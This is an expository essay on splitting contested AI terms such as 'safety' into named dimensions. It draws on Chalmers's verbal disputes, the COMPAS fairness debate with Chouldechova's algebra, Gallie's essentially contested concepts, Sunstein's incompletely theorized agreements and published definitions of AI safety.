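# Shared decomposed definitions for contested AI terms: safety, control and dangerous capability

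## What a decomposed definition is and how to tell whether it works

People who argue about artificial intelligence often mean different things by common words such as *safety*, *control* and *dangerous capability*. A decomposed definition, one proposed remedy, replaces a single verdict, such as "safe" or "under control", with separate judgements on several named dimensions. A dimension is one component of the term that people can judge by itself, such as how severe a harm is or how hard it is to stop. The hope is that two people who accept the same dimensions can see whether they disagree about the word, the facts or values. Social scientists have analysed words like *democracy* this way for decades, and some researchers who evaluate AI systems now borrow their methods.

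Two people, Ana and Ben, might examine the same chatbot and disagree about whether it is safe. Ana says it is unsafe because she read several hundred of its replies and found remarks that insult disabled people. Ben says it is safe because he spent a week asking it for help with a chemical weapon and got nothing useful. Someone then asks them to drop the word "safe" and say how often the chatbot produces text that demeans people, and how much help it gives to someone who wants to build a weapon. They give the same answers: about six replies in a hundred, and none. So far, they have disagreed only about which of the chatbot's properties the word "safe" names. Then someone asks whether the company should release it next week. Ana says no and Ben says yes, because Ben will accept some insults for the sake of a useful product and Ana won't. This is a difference in values, which neither of them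 had stated while they were arguing over "safe".

Britain had a public argument of this kind in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would deal with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle said the work wouldn't change. In a written statement ten days later, published by the UK Parliament as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that the new name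 fitted the team's long-standing priorities and that his department handled bias through other programmes. But eWeek reported that the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

If the word "safety" is removed from that exchange, at least two questions remain: what the institute's staff had been working on, and whether the body that tests AI models for the state should also test them for bias. Only the first could be settled by checking records.

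The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, suggested that the new line might depend on whether a harm has a clear perpetrator, with the institute keeping those that do. This fits fraud and weapons well, but fits Kyle's statement less well because he also named risks that come from the models themselves, without a malicious user.

### Verbal and substantive disputes

A contested term is a word whose correct use competent speakers dispute, each knowing that others use it differently. The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, put *triangle* at one end of a range, since people routinely understand it in a single way, and *democracy* at the other. (Why some words stay contested is an old question in philosophy, and the next section takes it up.)

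A verbal dispute disappears once the parties stop using the shared word and say what they mean by it, while a substantive dispute remains because it is about facts or values. The philosopher David Chalmers takes his main example in *Verbal Disputes* from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. They agree on how both moved, so the dispute ends once somebody separates two senses of "go round".

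Chalmers turns this into a procedure. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough guide, it is part of the original dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original sentence too. If such a sentence exists, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If none exists, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in rare cases where the language has no other words for the matter.

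By barring the word "safe", Ana and Ben have learned that they disagree about whether the company should release the chatbot. If both of them take "safe" to mean, among other things, "fit to release", this disagreement was part of their first dispute, which was therefore partly verbal and partly substantive. Otherwise, the dispute over "safe" was verbal, and the disagreement about release is a separate, substantive one.

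Two of Chalmers's cautions matter for AI. First, whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what else they agree on, so nobody can say that "the safety debate" is verbal for everyone in it. It may be verbal between Ana and Ben but substantive between Ana and her sister. Second, verbal disputes can have large stakes. When a word appears in a law, a contract or an institute's remit, what it covers determines what people must do, and the parties can't simply agree to stop using it.

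Two people can also accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. If the chatbot had insulted people and also explained how to make nerve gas, Ana and Ben would both have called it unsafe and might never have noticed that they meant different things.

### From a loose idea to a measurement

Splitting a word into dimensions is one step in a longer process. The standard scheme for that process, from Adcock and Collier, has four levels. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted it for evaluating generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as their worked example.

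| Level | What it holds | Example: democracy | Example: demeaning text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to the word | Elections, liberties, majority rule, social equality | Every social group, every idea of what demeans |
| Systematized concept | The one formulation that a researcher adopts | Political rights and political liberties | Chosen groups and a list of linguistic patterns |
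| Indicators, or instruments | The procedure that produces a score | A ten-point scale | Annotators with written guidelines, or a classifier |
| Scores, or measurements | The results | 5 out of 10 for Mexico before 2000 | The number of patterns in each reply |

Decomposition happens between the background concept and the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier warn against relying on a one-sentence definition at this step. They argue that a usable definition must specify the concept's dimensions and how it differs from neighbouring concepts. Sometimes decomposition shows that one word has been used for several concepts. Theorists of democracy have treated majority rule and minority rights as components of a single idea, as dimensions to analyse separately, and as the basis for distinct types of democracy.

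The scheme is mainly useful for separating complaints about measurement from complaints about the definition. If someone objects to Mexico's score of 5, they may think the scale misapplies the definition. Or they may accept the scoring but reject the definition, perhaps because it includes elections and leaves out economic equality. Improving the scale will not resolve the second objection. Adcock and Collier also advise researchers to defend their definition by the purpose it serves, rather than claim that it is what the word "really" means.

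Wallach and colleagues work through Ana's half of the dispute. They choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. From earlier research, they take a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in a reply is the total number of times these patterns appear in it. They then consider whether sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers who need more training should do the counting. Because the list exists before the instrument does, people who can't read code can object to the list. A colleague might notice that it has no slurs, or a disabled reader might say it should include calling disabled people "inspirational".

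In machine learning, they say, researchers often go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard test sets) for stereotyping, have only high-level definitions of a stereotype. The crowdworkers therefore had to use their own understandings, which could conflict, for example over whether a true generalisation is a stereotype. Each benchmark still yields one number, and readers can't tell from it whether the crowdworkers disagreed.

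A definition also needs a rule for turning scores on the dimensions into a verdict, and agreement on the dimensions doesn't supply one. The chatbot's number of demeaning replies in a hundred, *d*, is 6, and its amount of weapons help on a scale from 0 to 10, *w*, is 0. Ana calls a system safe if *d* ≤ 1 and *w* ≤ 1. Ben calls it safe if *w* ≤ 1, whatever *d* is. They agree on the dimensions and the scores but differ over one threshold, the level on a dimension at which a rule, duty or label begins to apply. Adding the scores works well enough for counts of linguistic patterns, but it would be a bad compromise here because a chatbot with *d* = 0 and *w* = 6 would get the same total as this one, which neither Ana nor Ben would accept.

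### Agreed texts, parallel glossaries and lists of dimensions

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, lists "harmonized terminology" among the field's needs, though not among the ten priorities scored as most important. The phrase could describe at least three products, so people who call for shared terminology may want different things.

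An agreed text is one wording that every party accepts. In a parallel glossary, each side defines the same terms in its own words. Translation can be a reason to prefer the glossary. The Center for AI Policy notes that Chinese has a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so an English text that depends on the difference has no word-for-word Chinese counterpart. Anyone who writes US and Chinese glossaries, which a later section covers, has to deal with this. A parallel glossary works if a reader of both lists can predict how each side will judge a new case, even if nobody changes their mind.

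A list of dimensions with no agreed verdict settles less than a common text, so it may be easier to agree on. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made such a list for the dispute among researchers over whether to work on "near-term" or "long-term" AI problems. They found that the two labels mix four matters of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, neither label describes research on how today's algorithms will affect inequality decades from now well. The list doesn't rank problems by priority, and Prunkl and Whittlestone grant that people will still disagree about where a given issue belongs on it.

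The list can shift a dispute to a different question. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom's argument did not assume they would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men actually disagree about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk now. That is plausible, but Prunkl and Whittlestone don't report asking either man whether he agrees.

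### A test for whether a definition worked

A simple test would fill that gap. The tester chooses a concrete event or system for which each party can say whether the term applies, and describes this test case in enough detail that nobody has to guess at the facts. The tester asks each party separately for a verdict and reasons. The parties then adopt the definition and judge the same case again, and the tester compares their answers from before and after. There are three possible results.

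- The disagreement is *dissolved* if it disappears. Ana and Ben report the two scores in place of the word "safe", find that they also agree about the release, and have nothing left to dispute.
- It is *located* if it remains but the parties can trace it to a named dimension. Ana and Ben may differ over how many insults are tolerable, which is a question of values. Or Ana may suspect that a trained chemist would get more out of the chatbot than Ben did, which is a question of fact that an experiment could answer.
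- It is *hidden* if both accept the wording and still judge the same case differently. Suppose they both sign the sentence "a chatbot is safe if it does no serious harm". Ana still says unsafe, Ben still says safe, and each thinks that the sentence is on their side.

Hidden disagreement is familiar in law. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) reproduces a passage in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes agreements on a principle that leave open how it applies. For example, people know that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such agreements crucial to the making of constitutions. Hidden disagreement therefore need not be a failure, since it may be what allowed the parties to sign anything. It becomes a problem when somebody has to apply the text, which a company deciding whether to release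 a model has to do immediately.

Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people agree on a particular practice without agreeing on the theory behind it, so the test has to collect reasons as well as verdicts. If Ana and Ben both say "unsafe" after reading the definition, they may now share a view, or they may have different reasons for using the same word. We can't distinguish these possibilities with a case that scores badly on every dimension. The useful cases score badly on one dimension and well on another, like the original chatbot.

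The verdict from before the definition matters just as much. Without it, a definition gets the credit for agreement that already existed.

Decomposed definitions can fail the test too, because people can also contest the words that name the dimensions. Adcock and Collier describe elected civilian governments in parts of Central and South America that had little authority over their own armed forces, yet could score high on democracy under the usual procedural definition. Scholars added the condition that the elected government must have, to a reasonable degree, the power to rule. This condition was widely accepted among scholars who used that kind of definition, though debate continued over the scores of particular countries. That looks more like located than hidden disagreement, since everyone now knew that military power was the issue, but people can still interpret "to a reasonable degree"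 differently. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the procedure and bar the new word as well.

### What a signature records

Signatures on a text don't show which of the three results occurred. The best example is a call for action rather than a definition. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered over 50,000 signatures within two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, mostly experts, asking why they had signed.

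Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it. But they shared a belief that AI development was going too fast, and they wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

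This student paper was not peer reviewed and rests on 37 replies from people who chose to answer, so the proportions may not hold for the other signatories. But the point only requires that some such signers exist. A signature shows that someone preferred signing to not signing, but not what they took the words to mean, what they thought beforehand, or how they would judge a case. People may also sign a definition more lightly than a public demand, since a definition by itself doesn't require them to do anything. To find out what effect a signed definition of "loss of control" had, somebody would have to ask each signatory separately whether a particular incident counts, then compare the answers with what they said before they signed.

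## Philosophical and mathematical arguments about splitting contested terms

Whether splitting a contested term helps depends on why people disagree about it. If they mean different things by it, listing the meanings should end the argument or at least turn it to a more useful question. But some philosophers think that people who argue over words like *democracy* or *art* are competing over one shared meaning, and that listing its components doesn't settle the dispute. Others think that people sometimes cooperate better without such a list.

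### Doing without the word

*Taboo Your Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post by an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, takes its name from a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In its example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Yudkowsky has them replace "sound" with the test each is applying. Albert's test is whether the event produces acoustic vibrations and Barry's is whether anyone has an auditory experience, and they agree about both. If they start to argue over "acoustic vibrations", they bar that term too and talk about pressure waves in a material, or write down the wave equation if necessary.

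Yudkowsky would rather have people describe what humans do or don't have, without using the phrase "free will" or its synonyms. He prefers this to asking them to define the phrase, because he thinks they would respond by talking at great length. He also warns against inventing a new word and using it in the same way as the old one.

The method can also show that an agreement is only verbal. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years, and would congratulate each other on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using words like "computers" or "think", their expectations might conflict. This was a thought experiment.

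His readers tried the method in the comments on his own phrase "Friendly AI", which meant roughly an AI whose goals are good for humanity. One of them proposed a process that steers the universe towards "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". Another asked for a restatement without "shared", "strong" or "attractor". A third pointed out that anyone trying to build such a system assumes that human aspirations have shared attractors. The exercise therefore exposed an assumption that could be false and is not apparent from the phrase "Friendly AI", but the reader who had pressed hardest for an explanation still had not received one. One commenter thought that the method only works in a language that already has enough words whose meaning people agree on.

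Chalmers, whose procedure split Ana and Ben's dispute into two parts, has a special version of it for questions of the form "What is X?". Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. Chalmers bars the word "freedom" and calls these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. The philosophers then look for a sentence about freedom₁ or freedom₂ that they disagree about, such as "moral responsibility requires freedom₂". If they find one, they have a clearer dispute than before. If they instead agree that freedom₁ brings a watered-down kind of responsibility, that freedom₂ would be really valuable, and so on, they were probably disagreeing only about the word.

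Chalmers can't see what would depend on whether freedom is *really* freedom₁ or freedom₂ once people agree about everything else, though a stubborn philosopher may still want to settle it. He suggests that instead of asking what X is, we decide which roles we want X to play and look for whatever can play them. *Safe* might have one role in a regulator's decision about whether to allow a release and another in a hospital's decision about whether to buy the product. The same property may not suit both roles, so we should expect several useful concepts of safety rather than a single correct one.

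Chalmers concedes that the procedure can leave people with no words to state their dispute. A Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. If they can't use "right", they can restate the disagreement with "ought". If they can't use "ought" either, they may agree on every remaining fact about the acts and be unable to state their disagreement, even though they still disagree. He calls this a *bedrock* dispute. His other candidates for bedrock words are "conscious" and "exist". So someone who can't restate a claim without its key word hasn't necessarily lost the argument.

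According to Chalmers, this excuse is only rarely available. If two people agree on all the other facts about a vehicle and still disagree about whether it is a "car", their disagreement isn't deep. "Safe" and "under control" seem closer to "car" than to "ought", because someone who calls a system unsafe can usually say what they think it might do. But most definitions of safety also refer to an *acceptable* level of risk, and people who try to explain "acceptable" may soon need the word "ought".

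### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known case of splitting a contested word in AI concerns *fair*. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and American courts have used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had marked about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

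Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. In both groups, roughly 60% of defendants marked as higher risk reoffended.

Both statements were true of the same data. ProPublica measured what share of the people who didn't reoffend had been flagged by the tool, which is the false-positive rate (FPR). Northpointe measured what share of the people flagged did reoffend, which is the tool's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). In Chalmers's notation, COMPAS was unfair₁ (by false-positive rate) and fair₂ (by precision).

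The argument didn't end there, as it had with Albert's tree, because many people wanted a tool that was fair in both senses. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a short piece of algebra to show why they generally can't have one. In a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate (the share who reoffend) and let FNR be the miss rate (the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag).

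1. In this group, *pN* people reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. A share PPV of all flags is correct. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which makes *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags in total.
3. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people don't reoffend. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of these people, and *N* cancels:

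FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags (70% of them correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
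| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. A better algorithm removes the conflict only if its flags are never wrong. The formula follows from how the rates are defined, so it also applies to a judge who flags people by instinct.

Equalizing the false-positive rates makes another measure worse, and the formula shows by how much. Suppose a court requires a false-positive rate of 7.5% in both groups and keeps the precision at 0.7. The tool must then miss 82.5% of the people who reoffend in the group with the higher base rate. If the court instead accepts a false-positive rate of 30% in both groups and keeps the miss rate at 0.3, the tool makes 240 wrong flags and the same 140 correct ones in the group with the lower base rate, so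 only 37% of its flags in that group are correct.

Splitting "fair" showed where the two sides disagreed but didn't resolve the disagreement. They wanted incompatible things, and somebody had to decide which mattered more. The split also made it easier to see the factual question of whether the base rates reflect actual conduct. Those rates come from official records, and if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same behavior, the recorded difference between the groups won't match the real one.

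Few lists of dimensions come with a proof like this. No mathematical result prevents a company from building a chatbot that neither insults people nor helps them make weapons. When two dimensions of safety seem to conflict, it helps to find out whether the conflict is logical, like the one proved here, or only hard to resolve in practice.

### Essentially contested concepts

Some philosophers would have expected people to keep arguing over fairness even after its meanings were listed. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gives social justice as an example of a concept whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". Two popular ideas of justice are that people should be rewarded according to merit and that everyone who cooperates should be assured a decent life. Gallie thinks such disputes can be genuine, and that people can support their sides with respectable evidence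 and arguments, even though no argument will settle them.

He explains the idea with an imaginary sport, a kind of skittles without points or official judges, in which each team has its own style of bowling. "The champions" means the team that plays best, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to win others over. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Everybody may admit this, but the other teams' supporters don't conclude that this team plays best.

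Gallie lists seven conditions for a concept of this kind and applies them to democracy.

| Condition | The champions | Democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word credits a valued achievement | Playing the game best | "Is it democratic?" has become a main test of any major policy |
| The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Speed, direction, height, swerve, spin | Power to choose and remove governments, equal access to office, active participation |
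| People can rank the parts differently | One team puts speed first, another direction | Any of the parts can come first |
| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Some alleys suit fast bowling better than others | Targets rise and fall with what politics allows |
| Each party knows that others contest its use, and uses the word against theirs | Supporters try to convert each other | Rival movements all claim the word |
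| All parties trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept | An earlier team that everyone admires | A long tradition of revolts against inequality |
| Competition over the word plausibly improves the achievement | Fast bowlers get better by trying to win supporters | Gallie leaves this open, since it may only fan conflict |

The second and third conditions amount to a decomposed definition. Gallie splits democracy into parts but denies that any general principle can rank them. He argues that if the parts were plain facts, it would be absurd to prefer one order to another without a special reason based on evidence or method. But people use words like "democracy" to praise and persuade, and for that purpose the order matters a great deal.

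Even if Ana and Ben agree on one threshold, different rankings can lead them to opposite verdicts. Suppose they replace their earlier separate limits with a weighted average. They score a new chatbot out of 10, where higher is better, and agree on 8 for refusing to help with weapons, 2 for avoiding insults and 5 for how easily its operator can shut it down. They also agree to call a chatbot safe if its weighted average is 5 or more. Ben weights the three scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while Ana weights them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

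Ben: 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2

Ana: 0.2 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8

So Ben calls the chatbot safe and Ana calls it unsafe, although they accept the same dimensions, scores and threshold.

Ana and Ben can at least now work out what might bring them to agree. They give shutdown the same weight, so its score doesn't affect the gap between their totals, which is 0.4 × (8 − 2) = 2.4. Ben's total would be 5.2 and Ana's 2.8 if the shutdown score were 0, and 7.2 and 4.8 if it were 10. Ben passes the chatbot and Ana fails it in either case, so research on shutdown wouldn't help them agree. Reducing the insults would, because raising that score from 2 to 4 would bring Ana's total to 5.0, which is a pass, and Ben's to 6.6. They could also compromise on weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the total would then be exactly 5, and the chatbot would pass only because the pass mark is "5 or more".

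Gallie considers the objection that the supporters may be confused, because "the champions" is one label for several achievements, such as the best fast bowling and the straightest bowling. In that case someone should separate the achievements, and the dispute would end. Gallie adds the last two conditions in his list to deal with this objection. The teams are playing the same game, he says, only if they have all learned it from an exemplar whose authority they recognise. Later interpreters often played this condition down, but Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie's theory by making it central.

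If Gallie and Evnine are right, anyone who says that "AI safety" is essentially contested, and so not worth splitting, has to name the exemplar, which isn't easy. An engineer might take aircraft certification as the model for safety, a civil-rights lawyer might take anti-discrimination law, and Yudkowsky's readers had in mind a machine that nobody has built. If these people have never recognised a common model, by Gallie's standard they may be using one word for several concepts, and splitting it should help. "Dangerous capability" fits his account even less well, since it doesn't name an achievement that people value.

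### Disputes about what a word should be used for

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree when they use it. They borrow an example from the linguist Chris Barker. At a party, a visitor who can see the physicist Richard Feynman across the room asks what counts as tall in this country. The host answers, "Feynman is tall." Because the visitor can already see Feynman's height, the answer tells them something about the local standard. If another local objects that Feynman isn't tall, the two locals are disagreeing about how people use the word, though both seem to be talking about Feynman.

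In that example, a fact about local usage would probably settle the matter. Plunkett and Sundell are more interested in cases where no such fact exists. Suppose Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for the party, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't. They may agree about how it tastes, and each may even be saying something true, given where each sets the threshold for "spicy". But Oscar is also pressing for a standard under which this chili is spicy, and Callie for one under which it isn't, and they can't adopt both. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers use a word in competing ways to influence how the group uses it, usually without saying so.

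This is a problem for a careless use of Chalmers's procedure. If somebody bars the word "spicy" and finds that Oscar and Callie agree about everything else to do with the food, their dispute counts as verbal. Oscar and Callie may then feel they have been told to stop arguing about something that matters, since whether they warn the guests may depend on whether they call the food spicy.

Chalmers counts the question of what a word ought to mean as substantive, and borrows the philosopher C. S. Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for it. In his example, astronomers who agreed about Pluto's physical properties still had to decide whether "planet" should cover it, given the word's role in science and popular culture. But his procedure sets aside any disagreement that bears on the original dispute only through the meaning of the disputed word, so someone who follows the procedure has to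 remember to return to that disagreement afterwards.

Anyone who splits a word should therefore also ask what will happen if the word applies. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe could both have accepted fair₁ and fair₂ as clear, useful concepts and still argued about which one a court should require when it asks for a "fair" tool.

Plunkett and Sundell conclude that a negotiation of this kind is always a strong candidate for explaining an argument over a value-laden word, though they don't claim that every such argument is one. They also conclude that nobody can infer from a real disagreement that the speakers share a meaning. One could test a particular dispute by asking the parties whether they accept an open restatement of it, in the form "we should use 'safe' for chatbots that...". Ana might well reject it, and say that she was describing the chatbot and doesn't care how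 anyone uses the word.

### The case for leaving a term partly open

Ana and Ben might have got further without their weights. If they had talked only about next week's release, they could have agreed to delay it for two weeks while the company dealt with the insults, Ana because insults are harmful and Ben because they put customers off.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in legal disputes routinely give only modest reasons for a result and move to something more particular when an abstraction divides them. A utilitarian and a Kantian can support the same speed limit because it prevents crashes, without discussing what makes an action right. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect. A decomposed definition can work against such agreements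 because it requires the parties to state premises they might have been wise to leave out.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies Sunstein's idea to the dispute between "near-term" and "long-term" AI researchers, whose labels Prunkl and Whittlestone had split into dimensions. Stix and Maas instead propose that the two camps cooperate on policy projects that both have reason to support, while keeping their own views of what matters most. The proposal is plausible wherever such projects exist. But the agreement covers only the chosen projects, so it gives the camps no way to handle a new case that divides them.

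In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the first decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, when professional zoologists depended on amateur naturalists and trappers for specimens. These groups valued the specimens for different reasons, but they cooperated through what Star and Griesemer call *boundary objects*, such as specimens, maps and forms. A boundary object has enough of a common identity for every group to recognise it, but is loose enough for each group to use in its own way.

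"AI safety" may work like this on a conference programme, bringing together people who would never agree on a definition. But the museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, also set strict rules. Collectors had to follow a standard method for preserving specimens and recording where and when they found them. Without those records, the specimens would have been of little use to the zoologists. The collectors had to agree on what to record, but not on why it mattered. A list of dimensions without weights or a verdict requires about as much agreement, so the example doesn't clearly favour leaving a word undefined.

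### Who benefits from an open term

An open term may also suit some people better than others. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. Because there is no shared rule for deciding when a system qualifies, scientists, companies and regulators can promote thresholds that fit their own purposes. Whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect a company's value, its rights under contracts and which regulations apply.

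To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones takes one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judges it by six approaches from the literature. (Survey questions about AGI vary in a similar way.)

| Approach | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Results on tasks, compared with people's | Holds |
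| Economic | Valuable work that a system can take over | Unclear without evidence about replaced labour |
| Capability levels | Depth and breadth of ability, on a ladder | Doesn't hold |
| Psychometric | A profile across human cognitive abilities | Doesn't hold |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns new tasks | Doesn't hold |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects the question | Refuses a yes or no |

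The framework then rates each of the five measuring approaches as low, partial or high on five criteria. One criterion is whether a definition specifies whom the machine is compared with. The performance approach rates low on this because "better than a human" could refer to the median adult or to an expert. A separate audit of particular definitions records who wrote them, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones declines to combine the ratings into a total because a total would erase the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. Ana's 3.8 and Ben's 6.2 illustrate the problem, since neither number shows that they agreed on every score.

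The paper gives good reason to think that a vague term creates an opportunity, but it doesn't show that anyone has kept the term vague on purpose. Aguilera Briones explicitly avoids inferring a motive from a benefit, and says that a definition isn't wrong just because its author profits from it. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges in the paper, a preprint, that independent raters still need to test the method. The verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025, so stronger systems may have changed some verdicts since. The different units of measurement remain, however, and better results on one don't show which unit should decide.

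Aguilera Briones also finds that AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept, but leaves undecided whether the rival parties recognise a common exemplar, the condition on which Evnine's defence depends.

The paper's argument is easier to reconcile with Sunstein's than it first appears, because Aguilera Briones judges definitions only by how well they publicly settle whether a system qualifies. A definition that only has to help people coordinate can be vaguer, and one meant to trigger precautions early can allow more false alarms. This is close to Chalmers's advice about roles. It suggests that a conference organiser can leave the meaning of "safety" open, while a regulator who uses the word to decide whether a model can be sold needs a firmer definition.

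It also matters who applies the word. When the parties to a lawsuit read an open phrase differently, a court decides between them. But if a company promises to release only "safe" models and decides itself which ones are safe, it can choose the reading that suits it after seeing the test results.

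## Comparing definitions of AI safety

Published definitions of AI safety differ so much that a product can meet one but not another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend one of the broadest in *What Is AI Safety?*, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes research on both biased algorithms and human extinction. They contrast this definition with the narrower Catastrophic Conception, which keeps the term wholly or mainly for catastrophes that future AI systems could cause.

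Engineers have older definitions of safety, such as those in Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who write technical standards. The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes a different wording from the guide, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The third edition (ISO/IEC, 2014) covers aspects of safety related to people, property or the environment.

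*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adds a few words to the first edition's definition: "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". It also extends "harm" to discrimination, misinformation and violations of privacy, which engineers had not usually counted. Two people could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a biased program is unsafe.

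Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. An AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a number computed from the message, so that he can detect accidental errors. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so to detect tampering Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues want to keep the two terms separate because accidents and attacks call for different tools.

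### Seven dimensions

Two definitions differ on a dimension if changing only that aspect of a case can change whether it meets one definition without changing whether it meets the other. The five definitions differ on at least seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Catastrophic usage | Guide 51 | Habli | Lin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of harm | Any | Extinction, permanent loss of human power | Harm to people, property or the environment | Any, including bias | Any, including bias |
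| Who suffers it | Anyone | Humanity or whole societies | Mostly people near the system | Anyone the use of AI affects | Individuals, environments, institutions |
| Severity | Any | Catastrophic | Any, weighed with its likelihood | Any, weighed with its likelihood | Any |
| Accident or misuse | Both | Both | Wording is silent | Accident; malicious harm is a security event | Accident; attacks belong to security |
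| Present or future | Both | Mainly future | Wording is silent | Wording is silent | Both |
| Model or whole system | Both | Mostly the AI itself | Whole system in its setting | AI in use, with the people around it | The AI system |
| Remaining risk | Not stated | Not stated | Whatever is tolerable | Whatever is acceptable, with those affected taking part | Not stated |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety as a field of research, while Habli and Lin and colleagues define it as a condition or property that AI can have. To apply a definition of the field to a product, we have to ask whether work on the product's faults would count as safety research.

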